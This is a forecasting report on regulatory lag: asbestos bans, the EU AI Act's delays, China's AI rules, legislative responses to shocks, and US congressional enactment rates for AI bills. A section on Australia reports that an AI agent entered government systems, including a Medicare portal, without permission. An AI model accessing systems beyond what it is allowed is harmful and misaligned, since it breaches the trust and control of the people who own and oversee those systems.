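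Asbestos bans came closer together in western Europe. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *Chronology of Asbestos Bans and Restrictions* lists bans in Sweden in 1986, the Netherlands in 1991, Finland and Italy in 1992, Germany in 1993, France in 1996 and the UK in 1999. The median is 1992 and the spread is 13 years. An EU directive required member states that had not yet acted to end nearly all remaining use by 2005, which would have limited the spread even if some governments had been reluctant.

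Bans are a late and strict form of regulation, so these figures overstate the time to a first binding rule. The UK government, for example, accepted in 1983 that lead should be phased out of petrol, but leaded petrol stayed on sale until 2000, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium.

*Implementation of National Policies for a Total Asbestos Ban* used a hazard model to compare countries. Those that had ratified both the international convention on asbestos safety and the one on hazardous waste had about 42 times the hazard of adopting a total ban (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 383), so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Governments that were already planning a ban may have been more willing to ratify, in which case the ratio overstates the conventions' effect.

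Hardly anyone has collected comparable data on digital technology. Informal notes from 2013, later posted on an online forum, concluded that governments respond on the scale of political cycles. Their author inferred that a rapid advance in AI could play out over five years or more without meaningful political control. The notes rest on a few cases, mainly computer hacking, high-frequency trading and self-driving cars, and most of the evidence is American. The lag was about two decades for hacking but six years for self-driving cars, counting from when the first vehicles completed a desert race organised by the US military to when Nevada passed a law in 2011. Nevada's law cleared the way for testing, so it is weak evidence of how fast governments restrict a technology.

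The notes included a forecast that high-frequency trading would not face significant regulation for years. The EU adopted its rules within a year, but they took more than four years to apply, so the forecast was correct only if judged by when the rules began to apply.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns AI that controls robots and other machines, proposes measuring three parts of the delay separately: how long authorities take to learn of a change, how long institutions take to respond, and how long the people affected take to adjust. This would show whether a slow response came from ignorance or from slow lawmaking, but the proposal has not yet produced any data.

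### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The table gives the main dates since then, based on *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament researchers last updated in October 2026.

| Stage | Date | Years after proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the final text | July 2024 | 3.2 |
| First eight prohibitions apply | February 2025 | 3.8 |
| Duties apply to developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 4.3 |
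| Most other rules apply, and enforcement of the model rules begins | August 2026 | 5.3 |
| Ninth prohibition applies | December 2026 | 5.6 |
| Rules apply to listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2027, originally August 2026 | 6.6 |
| Rules apply to high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2028, originally August 2027 | 7.3 |

Legislators postponed the high-risk rules, the core of the original proposal, by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for products. The Council gave final approval to the amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), little more than a month before the first of these rules would have applied.

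One reason for the postponement was a shortage of technical standards, which companies can follow to show that they comply. In May 2023 the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and the first standard came out only in October 2026. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and have only bought the EU more time.

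A forecaster could have predicted the delay from the missed deadlines. When a law depends on standards that do not exist yet, its official application date is less certain than the text suggests. The omnibus also added the ninth prohibition, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives December 2026 as the date for that ban, about half a year after legislators approved it.

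### China's rules on algorithms and generative AI

China regulated narrower parts of AI much faster. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, and the final version took effect in March 2022. It published draft rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated text, images, audio and video, in January 2022, and the final version took effect a year later. It published draft measures on generative AI services in April 2023, and the final measures took effect four months later, on 15 August. They exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public in China.

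Government agencies issued all three sets of rules without a legislative vote, while the AI Act needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the EU's national governments. The fair comparison for China's rules would be a regulation issued by an existing agency, such as the US registration rule for drones.

The deep synthesis rules also show that a lag can be negative. The regulator issued them on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Counting from ChatGPT's release to the generative AI measures gives a lag of eight and a half months, but overlooks that China had already issued binding rules on AI-generated text.

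### How long was the lag for AI?

For the AI Act, the lag can be anything from a year and a half to 70 years:

| Starting date | Years to adoption (June 2024) | Years to first prohibitions (February 2025) | Years to enforcement of model rules (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop that founded the field, 1956 | 68 | 69 | 70 |
| Report of racial bias in a tool for predicting reoffending, 2016 | 8.1 | 8.7 | 10.2 |
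| OpenAI's first GPT model, 2018 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 8.1 |
| Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.7 |

The lag in the ChatGPT row is short because the Commission had proposed the Act 19 months before ChatGPT was released. Legislators then added a chapter on general-purpose models to a bill that was already well advanced. A forecaster who expects the EU to regulate some future capability within 18 months is therefore assuming that a suitable bill will already be under negotiation.

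The first row is just as unhelpful, because there was little AI in use to regulate for most of those 70 years. For a new AI capability, first wide use is probably the best available starting date, provided the forecaster also checks which laws and bills already cover it. The United States would be a censored case in this count because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, although several states have AI laws.

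Even a rule that is adopted quickly can be designed for an older version of the technology. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that such thresholds may become less useful, because developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers questions. The lag to the first rule doesn't include the time lawmakers need to update it.

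### Have lags become shorter?

In the first table, the three technologies from before 1950 had lags from invention of 23, 52 and 80 years, while the five later ones had lags of between four and 28. The lag therefore seems to have shortened, but the table, like the data on trade talks, leaves out slow recent cases. A technology invented in 1997, for example, cannot yet have a lag of more than 29 years.

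Governments now have regulators and laws that they lacked a century ago, and they can apply these to some new technologies. The US aviation regulator already had authority over aircraft when consumer drones appeared, so it could require registration without waiting for a new agency. Four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through it. Regulators can also act within weeks of a disaster if they have the necessary powers. There is less reason to expect modern governments to be quick when a rule would need new legislation.

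Asbestos provides some evidence of faster change. *Trends and the Economic Effect of Asbestos Bans and Decline in Asbestos* (Allen, Baez and colleagues, 2018) found that countries had come to reduce their use of it more quickly. But countries that acted later had safer substitutes and other governments' experience to draw on, advantages that the first countries to regulate a new technology lack.

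Changes in how technologies spread can also alter the measured lag. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites research by the economists Comin and Mestieri, who found that inventions now reach a second country sooner but may take longer to spread widely within a population. If wide use does take longer, the lag between invention and regulation could grow even if lawmakers responded to wide use as quickly as before.

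Lawmakers may fall further behind AI development even if they legislate faster. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) lists one US measure, part of a law against human trafficking, that took 435 days from proposal to enactment. That is quick for legislation, but OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 less than 100 days apart.

### Technologies that nobody regulated

The first table includes only technologies that ended up with a binding rule, just as most of the datasets on treaty talks include only successes. Coad and colleagues' dataset has a milder form of the same bias. It compares many countries, but covers only products that governments came to disapprove of. Neither can show how likely a new technology is to be regulated at all.

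The effect on the median can be large. If, for illustration, eight more technologies had gone 30 years without a dedicated rule, only six of the 16 would have had one by year 28, leaving 62.5% unregulated. The eight censored cases would then drop out of the count at year 30, and the survival curve would not cross 50% until leaded petrol's rule in year 52. The median lag would rise from 23 years to 52, but that figure would be fragile because it depends entirely on leaded petrol and cars, the two technologies left in the count.

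A reference class for AI would be more useful if it included every technology for which a legislator or regulator had formally proposed a binding rule, whether or not the rule was adopted, and measured time from the proposal. Adding every unregulated invention would make the class too broad. Nobody has proposed a special law for most new products, so the lack of one does not show how slowly governments act.

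## How much faster do governments act after a shock?

After a shock, governments have sometimes adopted a new rule within five weeks and a new treaty within five months. In the quick cases, though, they usually had a draft or an existing rule to build on. In a comparison of 85 countries, those with worse disasters did not generally make bigger reforms.

The table times six well-known cases.

| Shock | Response | Days | Was there already a draft? |
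|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash in US share prices, 6 May 2010 | Trading pauses for single stocks, 10 June 2010 | 35 | Partly: market-wide pauses existed |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act, 26 October 2001 | 45 | Partly: Congress had seen some of the powers in 1996 |
| US press report on thalidomide, 15 July 1962 | Drug law, 10 October 1962 | 87 | Yes, a bill from 1961 |
| Chernobyl accident, 26 April 1986 | Two nuclear accident conventions, 26 September 1986 | 153 | Partly: non-binding guidelines existed |
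| End of the Cuban missile crisis, 28 October 1962 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 5 August 1963 | 281 | Yes, a draft treaty from August 1962 |
| COVID-19 declared an international emergency, 30 January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement adopted, 20 May 2025 | 1,937 | No draft treaty |

The median is 120 days, but this is a list of famous responses, not a sample of shocks.

### Treaties after Chernobyl, Cuba and COVID-19

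On 21 May 1986, 25 days after the Chernobyl accident, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) called for two agreements. One would require states to report accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and the other would organise emergency help. Experts from 62 countries agreed both texts between 21 July and 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The reporting convention took effect a month after its adoption, because only three states had to consent to it and they could do so by signing.

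The experts had earlier texts to work from. Watanabe recounts in *Multilateral conventions* that the agency had circulated model assistance agreements in 1967 and later issued guidelines on both subjects. The guidelines were partly a response to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. According to the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), experts did not meet to recommend them until June 1982, and the first set came out in January 1984. It therefore took nearly five years to produce non-binding advice after that accident, compared with five months to produce two treaties after the next one.

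The Chernobyl conventions also required little of governments. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons remained voluntary, and neither text set safety standards for reactors. Governments did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until June 1994, more than eight years after the accident.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, owed less to the Cuban missile crisis than its date suggests. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), the United States had floated such a ban in 1959 and 1961, and proposed one again with Britain on 27 August 1962, seven weeks before the crisis began. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected the idea until late spring 1963. Burr and Montford think the crisis increased both sides' interest in a test ban, but also credit secret messages between the leaders and a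 conciliatory speech by President Kennedy in June. The final talks took only 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty took about four years from the American suggestion of 1959, longer than the 2.9-year average for multilateral agreements. The lag also depends on which shock it is measured from. In 1954, fallout from an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and drew worldwide attention to the danger. The treaty followed more than nine years later.

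The Pandemic Agreement has been slow even by ordinary standards, although COVID-19 killed millions of people. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a negotiating body in December 2021, nearly two years into the emergency. It finished a text in April 2025 after 13 formal rounds of negotiations, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*. The members adopted the agreement that May, 41 months after creating the body. Amending WHO's existing health regulations, which already required governments to report outbreaks, was only a little faster, finishing in June 2024.

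States cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement yet. It opens for signature only after WHO members adopt an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products developed from them, and it then needs 60 ratifications, according to PAHO (2025), WHO's regional office for the Americas. Members were due to consider the annex in May 2026 but have now set a target of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). African governments insist that countries sharing pathogens get a fair return (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026).

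If members meet the new target, the agreement will open for signature more than seven years after the emergency began. The United States has said it will not take part (UN Geneva, 2025). Some delegations no longer feel much urgency and agreed at the September 2026 session that there was no reason to rush, according to Ramakrishnan (2026) in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*.

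### Domestic rules after three US shocks

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. On 15 July 1962, the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it. President Kennedy signed a stricter drug law 87 days later. But the drug's German maker had withdrawn it in late November 1961, and the American company had dropped its application by the end of that year, according to Global Health NOW. The lag is about ten and a half months if counted from the German withdrawal.

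The thalidomide shock helped pass a bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had written for other reasons. He had introduced it in April 1961, after a long investigation of the drug industry, and it had made little progress. Its best-known requirement, that companies prove their drugs work, would not have been needed to stop thalidomide, which Kelsey had held up on safety grounds under the old law.

The fastest response in the table, to the flash crash of 2010, needed no legislation. Share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, but the fall was slightly too small to trigger the market-wide trading halts that regulators had approved a year after the crash of 1987. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used its existing powers to approve similar halts for shares in individual large companies, initially as a six-month trial. Trading in a share would pause for five minutes if its price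 moved 10% within five minutes.

Another response to the same crash, a database to track every order from start to finish, took a decade. The SEC adopted the rule for it in July 2012, and firms started reporting to the system in June 2020.

The laws that followed the September 2001 attacks varied in the same way. Congress authorised military force within a week. The PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance powers, took 45 days, and a law putting airport screening under federal control took 69. The act creating the Department of Homeland Security took 440 days, even though a national commission had recommended a similar agency months before the attacks. Congress had removed some of the surveillance powers from an antiterrorism bill in 1996, and in 2001 it set many of them to expire after four years. As with treaties, an expiry date may have made agreement easier.

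### Policy windows

John Kingdon offered an explanation for this pattern in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. In his account, public problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely separately. Specialists may refine a proposal for years while nobody in power is interested. A policy window opens when a disaster draws attention to a problem or an election brings in new leaders, and advocates then have a brief chance to present their proposal as a solution. If they don't have one ready, the window usually closes before they can write it.

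Kingdon's account fits the drug law and the test ban well. It implies that the time from shock to law measures only the last stage of a longer process. A forecaster should therefore find out whether a suitable bill or draft treaty exists before assuming a quick response. An agency that already has the necessary powers can also respond quickly, as the SEC did.

The theory is weak as a forecasting tool because researchers often identify a window by the law that passed during it. To estimate how often windows produce laws, researchers would have to list the windows in advance, including those that later close with nothing done.

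### Do worse disasters lead to bigger reforms?

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) came closer to such a test by starting from disasters instead of laws. The researchers took 85 countries that had reported their progress on 22 disaster-prevention activities, each scored from 1 to 5. They calculated how much each country's average score changed from 2007–2011 to 2011–2015. They then compared that change with the number of disasters in 2007–2011 and the resulting deaths, people affected and economic losses, all measured against the country's own long-term average.

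Countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters did not improve more than others. The correlation was very weak and slightly negative, and the result held across disaster types and income levels. Japan's score did not change after the earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident of March 2011. But Chile, which also had unusually large losses, made the second-biggest improvement of the 85 countries.

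About 74% of the countries improved their scores. A researcher who looked only at countries hit by disasters would therefore have found reform after most disasters, and might have credited them with progress that was also happening in other countries.

The result does not rule out quick laws after individual shocks. Governments scored themselves, and a score for general progress can miss an important statute. Japan scored zero, but it passed a law creating a new nuclear regulator in June 2012, 15 months after the accident. Fast responses are also hard to detect because if a government reformed within months of a disaster in 2008, its higher score would already be part of the 2007–2011 baseline.

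*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) found that a mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in a US state by 15% over the following year. Republican legislatures passed more laws that loosened gun restrictions, while the paper found no significant effect on the laws passed by Democratic legislatures. So a forecaster who expects a shock to produce more laws also has to consider whether those laws will tighten or loosen restrictions.

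### Shocks that produced little or slow law

Some shocks make agreement less likely. In spring 1960 the nuclear powers had narrowed their differences on a test ban and hoped to settle the rest at a Paris summit in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory. Burr and Montford write that the chance of a deal at the summit then disappeared. An AI incident that one government blamed on another could have the same effect.

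A shock can also speed up one kind of law but not another. After the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, Congress approved a rescue of the financial system within 18 days. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main law to regulate banks more strictly, took 674 days.

A legislature sometimes responds to one shock but not to a similar one. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later a proposal to expand background checks on gun buyers got 54 votes in the Senate, six fewer than it needed. Congress passed no major gun law until June 2022, when President Biden signed one 32 days after a shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas. New York State also passed a law 32 days after Sandy Hook. A forecaster who counted only quick responses would include both laws but miss Congress's failure to pass one after Sandy Hook.

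### Why famous cases overstate the rate

Lists of quick government responses, like most datasets on treaty talks, leave out the failures. They can show how fast a government can respond, but not how likely it is to respond. They also usually record only the first or fastest government to act.

The total number of shocks could be very large. Nohrstedt and colleagues used a database of 10,976 natural disasters between 1970 and 2011. If 100 of them had led quickly to a national law, the rate would be about 0.9%. That would be too low for a forecast about a major AI disaster, because an event could qualify for the database with as few as ten deaths. The right reference class, which nobody seems to have built for technology, would contain shocks above some level of harm or publicity, chosen before anyone checked what governments did next.

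The missing failures matter most when a forecast assumes an alarming event, as many forecasts of an AI treaty or pause do. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 30% chance of such an event next year, and that it would raise the chance of a new law that year from 5% to 20%. The overall chance of a law is:

0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.095, or 9.5%.

A forecaster who treated the event as certain would estimate 20%. One who relied on the famous cases, where a law always followed, would replace the 0.20 with 1 and estimate about 34%.

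### Australia after the Medicare breach

In 2026, AI agents entered real computer systems without permission, giving governments the kind of shock that forecasters had imagined. In June, an OpenAI agent got into Australian government websites, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI told the government in September.

| Australian response | Date |
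|---|---|
| Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's government commissions a rapid review | September 2026 |
| OpenAI executive apologises at a parliamentary committee hearing | October 2026 |
| Government accepts all 18 of the review's recommendations | 10 November 2026 |
| New AI laws, possibly with mandatory reporting of breaches | From 2027 |

Australia thus accepted a set of recommendations about two months after learning of the breach, but it had not adopted a binding rule by then. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) states in its headline that Australia will require incident reporting, but the recommendation it quotes is only that the government "consider" doing so. The review also asked for options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents. The government plans a dedicated AI regulator and significant penalties, according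 to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The recommendations were accepted about five months after the June breach, but for roughly three of those months the government did not know what had happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts also revealed delays inside the government. Thalidomide's dangers were at least public in Europe before American politicians took notice. With AI, the developer may be the only one who knows a shock has occurred, so the lag may depend partly on how quickly companies disclose incidents.

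A law in 2027 would be only partly a result of the breach. The government was already taking a harder line on AI before OpenAI's disclosure, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). By Kingdon's account, that makes a quick law more likely, because officials had plans to build on. For now, Australia is a censored case, and one country's response is too little evidence to estimate a rate.

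## How often does a bill in the US Congress become law?

About 2% to 4% of the bills introduced in recent Congresses became law under their own names. Congress enacts many more as parts of larger bills. A bill's chances improve greatly once it has passed one chamber.

The table includes joint resolutions, which become law in the same way as bills. The counts of laws come from the National Archives' *Previous Sessions of Congress Public Law Numbers* and, for the current Congress, its *Public Laws*.

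| Congress | Years | Introduced | Laws | Enactment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th | 2017–2018 | About 11,400 | 442 | 3.9% |
| 116th | 2019–2020 | About 14,400 | 344 | 2.4% |
| 117th | 2021–2022 | About 15,200 | 362 | 2.4% |
| 118th | 2023–2024 | 16,554 | 274 | 1.7% |
| 119th, to 23 November 2026 | 2025–2026 | At least 16,400 | 149 | 0.9% |

The rate has fallen because members introduce more bills and Congress passes fewer of them. The Congress of 1999–2000 enacted 580 laws, more than twice as many as the 118th.

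The 119th Congress's rate of 0.9% will probably rise, because many bills become law in the last few days of a Congress. The annual defence act that President Biden signed on 23 December 2024 was the 159th law of the 118th Congress. Another 115 laws, 42% of the total, followed within two weeks. If the 119th Congress also adds 115 laws, its rate will be about 1.6%.

### How the chances change at each stage

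The Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) and the same table for the following year (2026) show how far bills got in the 118th Congress.

| Stage | Bills that reached it | Share of all introduced | Share of these that became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 16,554 | 100% | 1.7% |
| Approved by a committee | 1,404 | 8.5% | At most 20% |
| Passed one chamber | 962 | 5.8% | 28% |
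| Passed both chambers | 290 | 1.8% | 94% |
| Became law | 274 | 1.7% | – |

The 20% is a maximum because some laws skipped the committee stage. For example, on 1 March 2023 a senator introduced a bill to declassify intelligence on the origins of COVID-19, and the Senate passed it the same day. President Biden signed it 19 days later. He vetoed 13 of the 16 bills that passed both chambers but did not become law.

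A forecaster should therefore start at about 28%, rather than 1.7%, for a bill that has just passed the House. But that average covers very different bills. The laws of 2025 and 2026 include ones that named a veterans' clinic in New Jersey, awarded gold medals to the 1980 Olympic ice hockey team and arranged a time capsule. A contested bill on AI would be harder to pass than any of these.

### Why members introduce bills that will not pass

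Introducing a bill takes a member of Congress little effort. It can show voters where the member stands, draw attention to a problem, or supply text for a later law. Jackson (2025), in *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence*, expected more AI bills before the 2026 elections, partly because members would want to stand out from their colleagues.

Members also often introduce the same proposal in both the House and the Senate. Normally only one of these companion bills can become law. The American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists companions for several AI bills, including one that would let copyright owners find out whether developers had trained models on their work.

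Leaders who control the agenda usually never schedule a vote on these bills. The low enactment rate is therefore weak evidence of how a bill would do if party leaders wanted to pass it.

### Bills that become law inside other bills

Congress has to pass some laws every year, such as those that fund the government, and members try to add their own proposals to them. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, call a bill enacted this way a "hitchhiker" and find that more Senate bills became law as hitchhikers on House bills than on their own. According to research described by the Center for Effective Lawmaking, Congress as a whole now enacts more bills inside other measures than separately.

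This can change the count a lot. For 2025, Mediaite's *Congress Sets Records in 2025 for Longest Shutdown, Fewest Bills, Retirements* (2025) reported a Washington Post figure of 38 bills, while GovTrack.us' *Congress’s productive 2025* counted 196. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *House Bills Which Have Become Public Laws*, which lists every law from that session, explains most of the smaller differences.

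| Count for 2025 | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 38 | Bills signed by 22 December |
| GovTrack.us, separate laws only | 61 | Those 38 bills and 23 joint resolutions |
| National Archives | 72 | Those 61 laws and 11 bills signed later |
| GovTrack.us, with hitchhikers | 196 | Separate laws and bills enacted inside them |

Including hitchhikers roughly triples the number of bills enacted. If the same ratio had held throughout the 118th Congress, its enactment rate would have been about 5% instead of 1.7%. Even that might be too low, because Casas and colleagues had not yet counted bills enacted only in part or in a later Congress when they wrote *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*.

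A law's title can also be misleading about its contents. The official list describes one law of December 2025 as an act to remove a man's remains from a military cemetery in Texas. Congress had replaced the text of that bill with the 1,259-page defence act for 2026. A forecaster who searched the list for "defense" or "artificial intelligence" would miss this law.

### Two counts of AI legislation

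Two datasets of similar size seem to conflict on whether Congress passes laws on AI. In a poster for the AI research conference NeurIPS 2025, Khan, Rushdi and Akengin followed 150 AI bills from 2017 to August 2025 and recorded where each one stopped.

| Outcome | Bills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled in committee | 89 | 59% |
| No action after introduction | 26 | 17% |
| Expired without action | 14 | 9% |
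| Placed on a chamber's calendar but not taken up | 13 | 9% |
| Passed | 3 | 2% |
| Voted down | 1 | 1% |
| Not accounted for | 4 | 3% |

None of the three AI bills that passed was about AI safety. Khan and colleagues argue that AI bills do worse than others, with 4.23% reaching a final outcome compared with 6.25% of all bills. But by their own totals, four of the 150 AI bills did, or 2.7%. The 2% that passed is close to the ordinary enactment rate, and some of the bills were still pending when the data ended, so the dataset doesn't show that Congress is less likely to pass AI bills than other bills.

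They also report that bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall (p = 0.027). If sponsors made no difference, a result at least that strong would occur by chance 2.7% of the time. But they tested 12 factors, and if none of them mattered, the chance that at least one of 12 independent tests would produce such a result is 1 − 0.973^12, or about 28%. This evidence is too weak to justify giving an AI bill lower odds because it has many sponsors.

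The other dataset is AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies run by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. Its *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* counts 147 AI-related enactments between January 2020 and March 2025, most of them from annual defence acts. For example, one section of the defence act for 2025 created an AI security centre in the National Security Agency. Most of the 147 order studies, support research or bring experts together, and very few place concrete requirements on AI systems.

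Both counts can be right because Khan and colleagues counted bills, most of which failed, while AGORA counts provisions that Congress enacted. A single defence act can contribute dozens of provisions. AGORA cannot be used to calculate a success rate because it leaves out proposals that failed.

The bill data, adjusted for the stage a bill has reached, are the better starting point for forecasting whether a particular AI bill will pass on its own. AGORA is more useful for forecasting whether Congress will enact any AI provision next year. It records about 28 such provisions a year, and Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than six decades, so it will almost certainly enact at least one. Neither dataset gives a good rate for binding rules on AI developers, because both contain so few examples.

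The choice of search terms also affects counts of AI bills. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted 173 pieces of legislation that focused on or mentioned AI in the 116th Congress, more than Khan and colleagues included for eight years. Jackson cites a tally of 22 AI bills for the first half of 2025. That tally left out the Take It Down Act, even though the law covers AI-generated intimate images and had already passed.

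### Why many unlikely bills do not make a likely law

A forecaster might reason that even if each AI bill has only a 1% chance, one of 150 will probably pass. If the bills were independent, the chance that at least one became law would be:

1 − 0.99^150 ≈ 0.78, or 78%.

But the outcomes of bills on the same subject are not independent. The bills often go to the same committee, need support from the same party leaders and face the same president. The American Action Forum's tracker lists three Senate bills, sponsored by Mark Warner, Jim Banks and Josh Hawley, that would collect information about AI's effects on jobs. All three went to the same committee, so its chair could hold up all of them. If Congress passed one, it would have less reason to pass the others.

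Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that congressional leaders decide to pass AI legislation. If they do, each of the 150 bills has a 10% chance. If they don't, none can pass. Each bill still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one passes is now:

0.10 × (1 − 0.90^150) ≈ 0.10, or 10%.

This assumes that the bills are independent once leaders have decided to act, which is still too generous. Even so, the estimated chance that at least one bill passes falls from 78% to 10%, although each bill's own chance is unchanged. Doubling the number of bills to 300 would leave the estimate at 10%, whereas treating all the bills as fully independent would raise it to 95%.

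The number of AI bills in Congress roughly doubled, from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). If each bill had an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would have risen from 59% to 84%. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law in either year. More bills can reflect growing interest, but they can also mean that more members want to be associated with a popular subject.

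The calculation also gives the chance that any AI bill passes, including a minor one on training or research, which is not what most forecasters want to know. Three of Khan and colleagues' 150 bills passed, so a forecast that at least one would pass was correct, but a forecast of an AI safety law based on the same arithmetic was wrong.

### A better reference class for a major AI law

To estimate how likely Congress is to pass any major AI law, a forecaster can count political issues instead of bills. AI regulation is then one case, whether members introduce ten bills on it or 150. The political scientist Sarah Binder measures gridlock by listing the most prominent issues in each Congress, finding the bills on each, and checking whether any became law. Her score is the share of issues on which Congress failed to act. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions*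 (2025) used an AI agent to follow similar steps, and its issues for the 116th Congress included "Tech Regulation and Privacy".

Forecasters still have to decide which laws count as action. The Take It Down Act, for example, would count as action on deepfakes, such as AI-generated intimate images, but not on the safety of advanced models.

A cruder method is to count whole Congresses. None of the four that sat between 2017 and 2024 passed a comprehensive AI law, so Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1/(4 + 2), or about 17%, chance of passing one. That is a more sensible starting point than 78%, but recent developments should change the estimate a lot, because four cases are very few and AI was a minor political issue in the first two.

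### Attempts to override state AI laws

The most prominent federal fight over AI has been over whether to stop states from regulating it. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove this provision, then passed the rest of the bill. Some accounts date the vote to June because the Senate's official day of 30 June ran into 1 July, as the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Status of Major Bills* shows.

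A proposal can fail even when it is attached to a bill that is likely to pass. The budget bill became law three days after the vote, without the ban. As Jackson observes, the 99 senators may have had 99 different reasons for their votes, so the result does not show that all of them would oppose every possible override.

Republican leaders tried again later in 2025 to pass an override of state AI laws, this time in the defence act, but the final text left it out. In December President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other agencies to look for ways to discourage them, though an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt at an override since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency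 Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). By October 2026 a dispute over Colorado's AI law had reached the courts, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI*.

On 4 June 2026, the Republican representative Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

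A bipartisan AI draft that would preempt state laws for three years was a possible compromise between members of Congress who wanted one national standard and those who wanted stricter regulation. But other House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups opposed it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A forecaster should therefore not treat sponsors from both parties as proof of broad support.

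### Frontier AI bills in late 2026

As of 23 November 2026, Congress had not passed a law regulating the most advanced AI models. None of the 77 laws on the National Archives list for the 2026 session has AI in its title, though larger laws on the list could contain AI provisions.

There are two broad proposals besides the Obernolte–Trahan draft. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to put advanced systems through a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deploying them. The American Leadership in AI Act, sponsored by Ted Lieu in the House, would set up a federal centre to define safety measures and standardise adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to make a system misbehave. The bill also covers research funding, worker training and deepfakes, and the American Action Forum lists seven House committees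 with a role in it. Its breadth gives more members a reason to support it, but also means that more committees can delay it.

Any of these proposals not enacted by 3 January 2027 will expire with the 119th Congress. The quickest way to enact one before then would be to include it in a larger bill. The defence act for 2027 was not among the laws signed by 23 November, so it could still include one. For a forecast with a deadline of 3 January, the text of that act is better evidence than the number of AI bills waiting in committee.

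## How often do AI bills pass in US states and in other parliaments?

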